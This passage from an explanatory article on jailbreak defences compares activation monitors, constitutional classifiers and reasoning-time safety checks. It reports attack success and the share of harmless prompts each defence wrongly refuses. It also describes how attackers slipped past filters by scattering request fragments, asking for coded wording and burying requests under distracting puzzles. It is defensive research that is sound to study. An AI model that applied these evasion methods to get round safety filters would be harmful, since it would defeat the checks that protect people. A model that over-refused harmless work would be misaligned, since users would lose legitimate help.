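A monitor can read a model's activations without changing them. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that the refusal signal weakens over a long puzzle trace, so a monitor that reads this signal might miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The harmfulness signal looks like a better choice because it often survives jailbreaks that suppress refusal.

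Mia and colleagues tested two defences against DeepInception, both based on the model's internal signals, using 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1 8B. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 42% of the time. SafeProbing, which checks for signs of safety awareness while the model writes, lowered this to 2%. With SafeProbing, the model refused 6.4% of 250 harmless prompts, slightly fewer than the 8.0% it refused without a defence. JBShield, which also alters the signals it reads, stopped the attack completely, but the model then refused 87.6% of the harmless prompts.

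SafeProbing had greater drawbacks on another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.4% to 7.6%, and the average response time nearly doubled, from 72 to 141 seconds. SafeProbing was also weaker against attacks that search for effective wording. On Llama-3.1, 12% of attempts with AutoDAN and 18% with TAP, a relative of PAIR, still succeeded.

### Reading the answer as it appears

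An output filter can stop a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each rule. The researchers add translations, rewordings and known jailbreak techniques, then train two classifiers on the results.

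The input classifier reads the prompt. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Distracting tasks have little effect on an output classifier because it doesn't have to do them. If the bread model works through ten additions and then explains how to bake a loaf, the classifier receives some sums followed by a recipe. It doesn't have to find the question in the prompt, and it never receives the instructions that led the model to answer.

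Harmless text could still hide a recipe if the classifier averaged its score over the whole answer. Suppose it gives each of 400 tokens of arithmetic a score of −4 and each of 40 tokens of recipe a score of 2, where positive means harmful. The average over the whole answer is

(400 × (−4) + 40 × 2) / 440 ≈ −3.5

which looks harmless. The average over the latest 16 tokens is 2 once the recipe is under way, however long the arithmetic was.

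Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use such a 16-token average to train a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations. In operation, they replace it with a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight. Either average keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer, without letting hundreds of earlier tokens mask a harmful passage.

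The training has to deal with harmless openings as well. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of arithmetic that sometimes comes before a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t. In the example, a token well inside the recipe gets e⁶ ≈ 400 times the weight of one in the sums. The probe learns mainly from the recipe, and can go on treating arithmetic as arithmetic.

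### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues had human attackers test one version of their system at length, but the low rate of false refusals they report is for a different version. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all questions in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and using techniques that included role-play. None of them got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it impractical to use.

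The improved version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in an automated test. The test used techniques that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, so it was a fair test of generalisation, but a person who studies the system for days would be harder to stop. The improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though false refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. It also required 23.7% more computation.

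Attackers later found ways past the two-classifier design. They scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier missed it. They also got the model to answer in substitute wording that meant little without the prompt, so the output classifier missed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation needed by screening every exchange with a lightweight check and running a larger classifier only when something looked suspicious.

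The table compares the versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
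| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because serious jailbreaks were so rare. If the first and last systems were equally robust, and every attempt were independent, the last would still do at least this well by chance about one time in seven. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours, though one may still exist. Participants in the third system's bounty programme found none either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

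The paper contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues. In its own comparison, however, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement doesn't come from the new design. Both rates are low partly because few people ask about anything close to these weapons, so they are weak evidence of how often the filter stops a chemistry teacher or a thriller writer. And since the filter covers only these subjects, it doesn't protect against a phishing email requested inside a story.

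Jailbreaks that got past the older, separate classifiers also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks of this kind. Filters can therefore reduce what an attacker gains even when they fail, although the gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that a better jailbreak could avoid much of the loss.

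### Why a small input filter may miss the request

An input filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects, which *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) calls "resource asymmetry". A filter as capable as the main model would take as much computing power to run. An attacker can therefore look for a way to disguise a prompt so that the main model can decode it but the filter can't.

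Small filters may be unable to decode disguised questions, which would explain why Llama Guard 2 let through every one in the tests by Upadhayay and colleagues. Larger models do seem to make better filters. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks. But even GPT-5 missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks from the Sapienza challenge. If a small filter misses a plainly worded question among ten sums, it must have failed for some other reason, because that question needs no decoding.

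*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) points out that most jailbreak research leaves out filters. Success rates measured without them therefore probably overstate how often a story or a list of tasks works on a product with good filters.

### Checking during the reasoning

Developers can also train a reasoning model to consider safety in its trace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which safety instructions worked better inside the trace than in the user's prompt. The proposed reason is that a reasoning model attends more to its own trace than to the prompt. If so, the same tendency would also help a puzzle attack, because the attack fills the trace with harmless work.

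The timing of the check therefore matters. The models that Yeo and colleagues trained write down the user's intention once, before answering. If the bread model notes at the start that the user wants a recipe and then does ten long additions, the note is hundreds of tokens back by the time the model reaches the question. None of the jailbreaks in their comparison relied on long unrelated work, so the results don't show how well the note would still guide the answer after such work.

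In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a separate analysis produces a safety report, which the protected model reads along with the query. The report is written before the model starts work, so it could miss the real purpose of some prompts. The paper warns that in long prompts and multi-step tasks, this purpose may become apparent only after the model has committed itself to a harmful course.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer, analyse whether the draft is safe, and only then reply. This later check seems better suited to distracting tasks, because any harmful instructions are already written out in the draft and the model no longer has to notice a short question among sums. The researchers discarded examples from the training data if the analysis contradicted its own verdict. They also showed the model that wrote the safe replies both the disguised request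 and its plain version, and found that a few hundred such examples were enough.

A late check may be less reliable because a long puzzle trace may also impair the model's judgement of the draft. Researchers could test this by placing the same check before, during and after a long puzzle and counting the refusals each time. They would also need to include harmless requests, because a model that repeatedly checks for danger may start to judge safe tasks as dangerous. Checking a draft also takes extra time even when the model refuses, because it has to write the draft first.

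### What legitimate users lose

Mia and colleagues compared 16 defences. Two of them blocked every harmful answer to plain requests on both models tested, but only because they refused everything, including harmless requests. Attack success rates alone are therefore not enough to judge a defence. The table gives results on Llama-3.1 8B for one of these two, Prompt Guard, and for four other defences.

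| Defence | DeepInception success | Average success, nine attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Reminder to be responsible | 8% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 |
| Intention Analysis | 0% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 15.7 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 |
| SafeDecoding | 44% | 17.6% | 6.4% | 14.6 |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0.0% | 100% | 14.2 |

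Intention Analysis and paraphrasing stopped DeepInception completely, but with either defence the model refused about a third of the harmless prompts. SafeDecoding, which steers the choice of each token towards safer text, halved the attacks' average success rate but did nothing against DeepInception's nested story. Response times make strict defences look faster than they are, because a refusal is quicker to write than an answer.

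The drawbacks also vary between models, so a developer can't assume that a defence with minor drawbacks on one model will work as well on another. The reminder raised refusals of harmless prompts by 14 points on Llama-3.1 but by only 2.4 on Qwen3.5-4B. Intention Analysis added about two seconds to Llama's response time but raised Qwen's from 72 to 165 seconds.

The harmless prompts in this comparison come from XSTest, a set designed to catch exaggerated caution. A typical prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). Such questions test whether a model overreacts to alarming words, but not whether it will still write a murder scene, play a historical villain, or work through a long list of unrelated jobs, the legitimate uses that a defence against these two techniques puts most at risk. A better test would use harmless stories about crime and long lists of harmless tasks,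 and would count every part the model declined.

Long lists of tasks are also a problem because many defences accept or reject a prompt as a whole. If one of the two answers in CCFC is a refusal, the user loses the sums and the sorted towns along with the recipe. CCFC also can't show the user anything until it has both answers. A filter that stops an answer partway lets the user keep the finished sums, but any tasks after the flagged passage go undone.

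Making an agent's final answer safe may not prevent harm from its earlier actions. Mia and colleagues found that a defence called Self-Eval eliminated harmful final answers under an attack on an agent's planning, but 93.6% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, about the same as without the defence. An agent may already have sent an email or run a program by the time a filter reads its final message, and blocking the message won't undo those actions.
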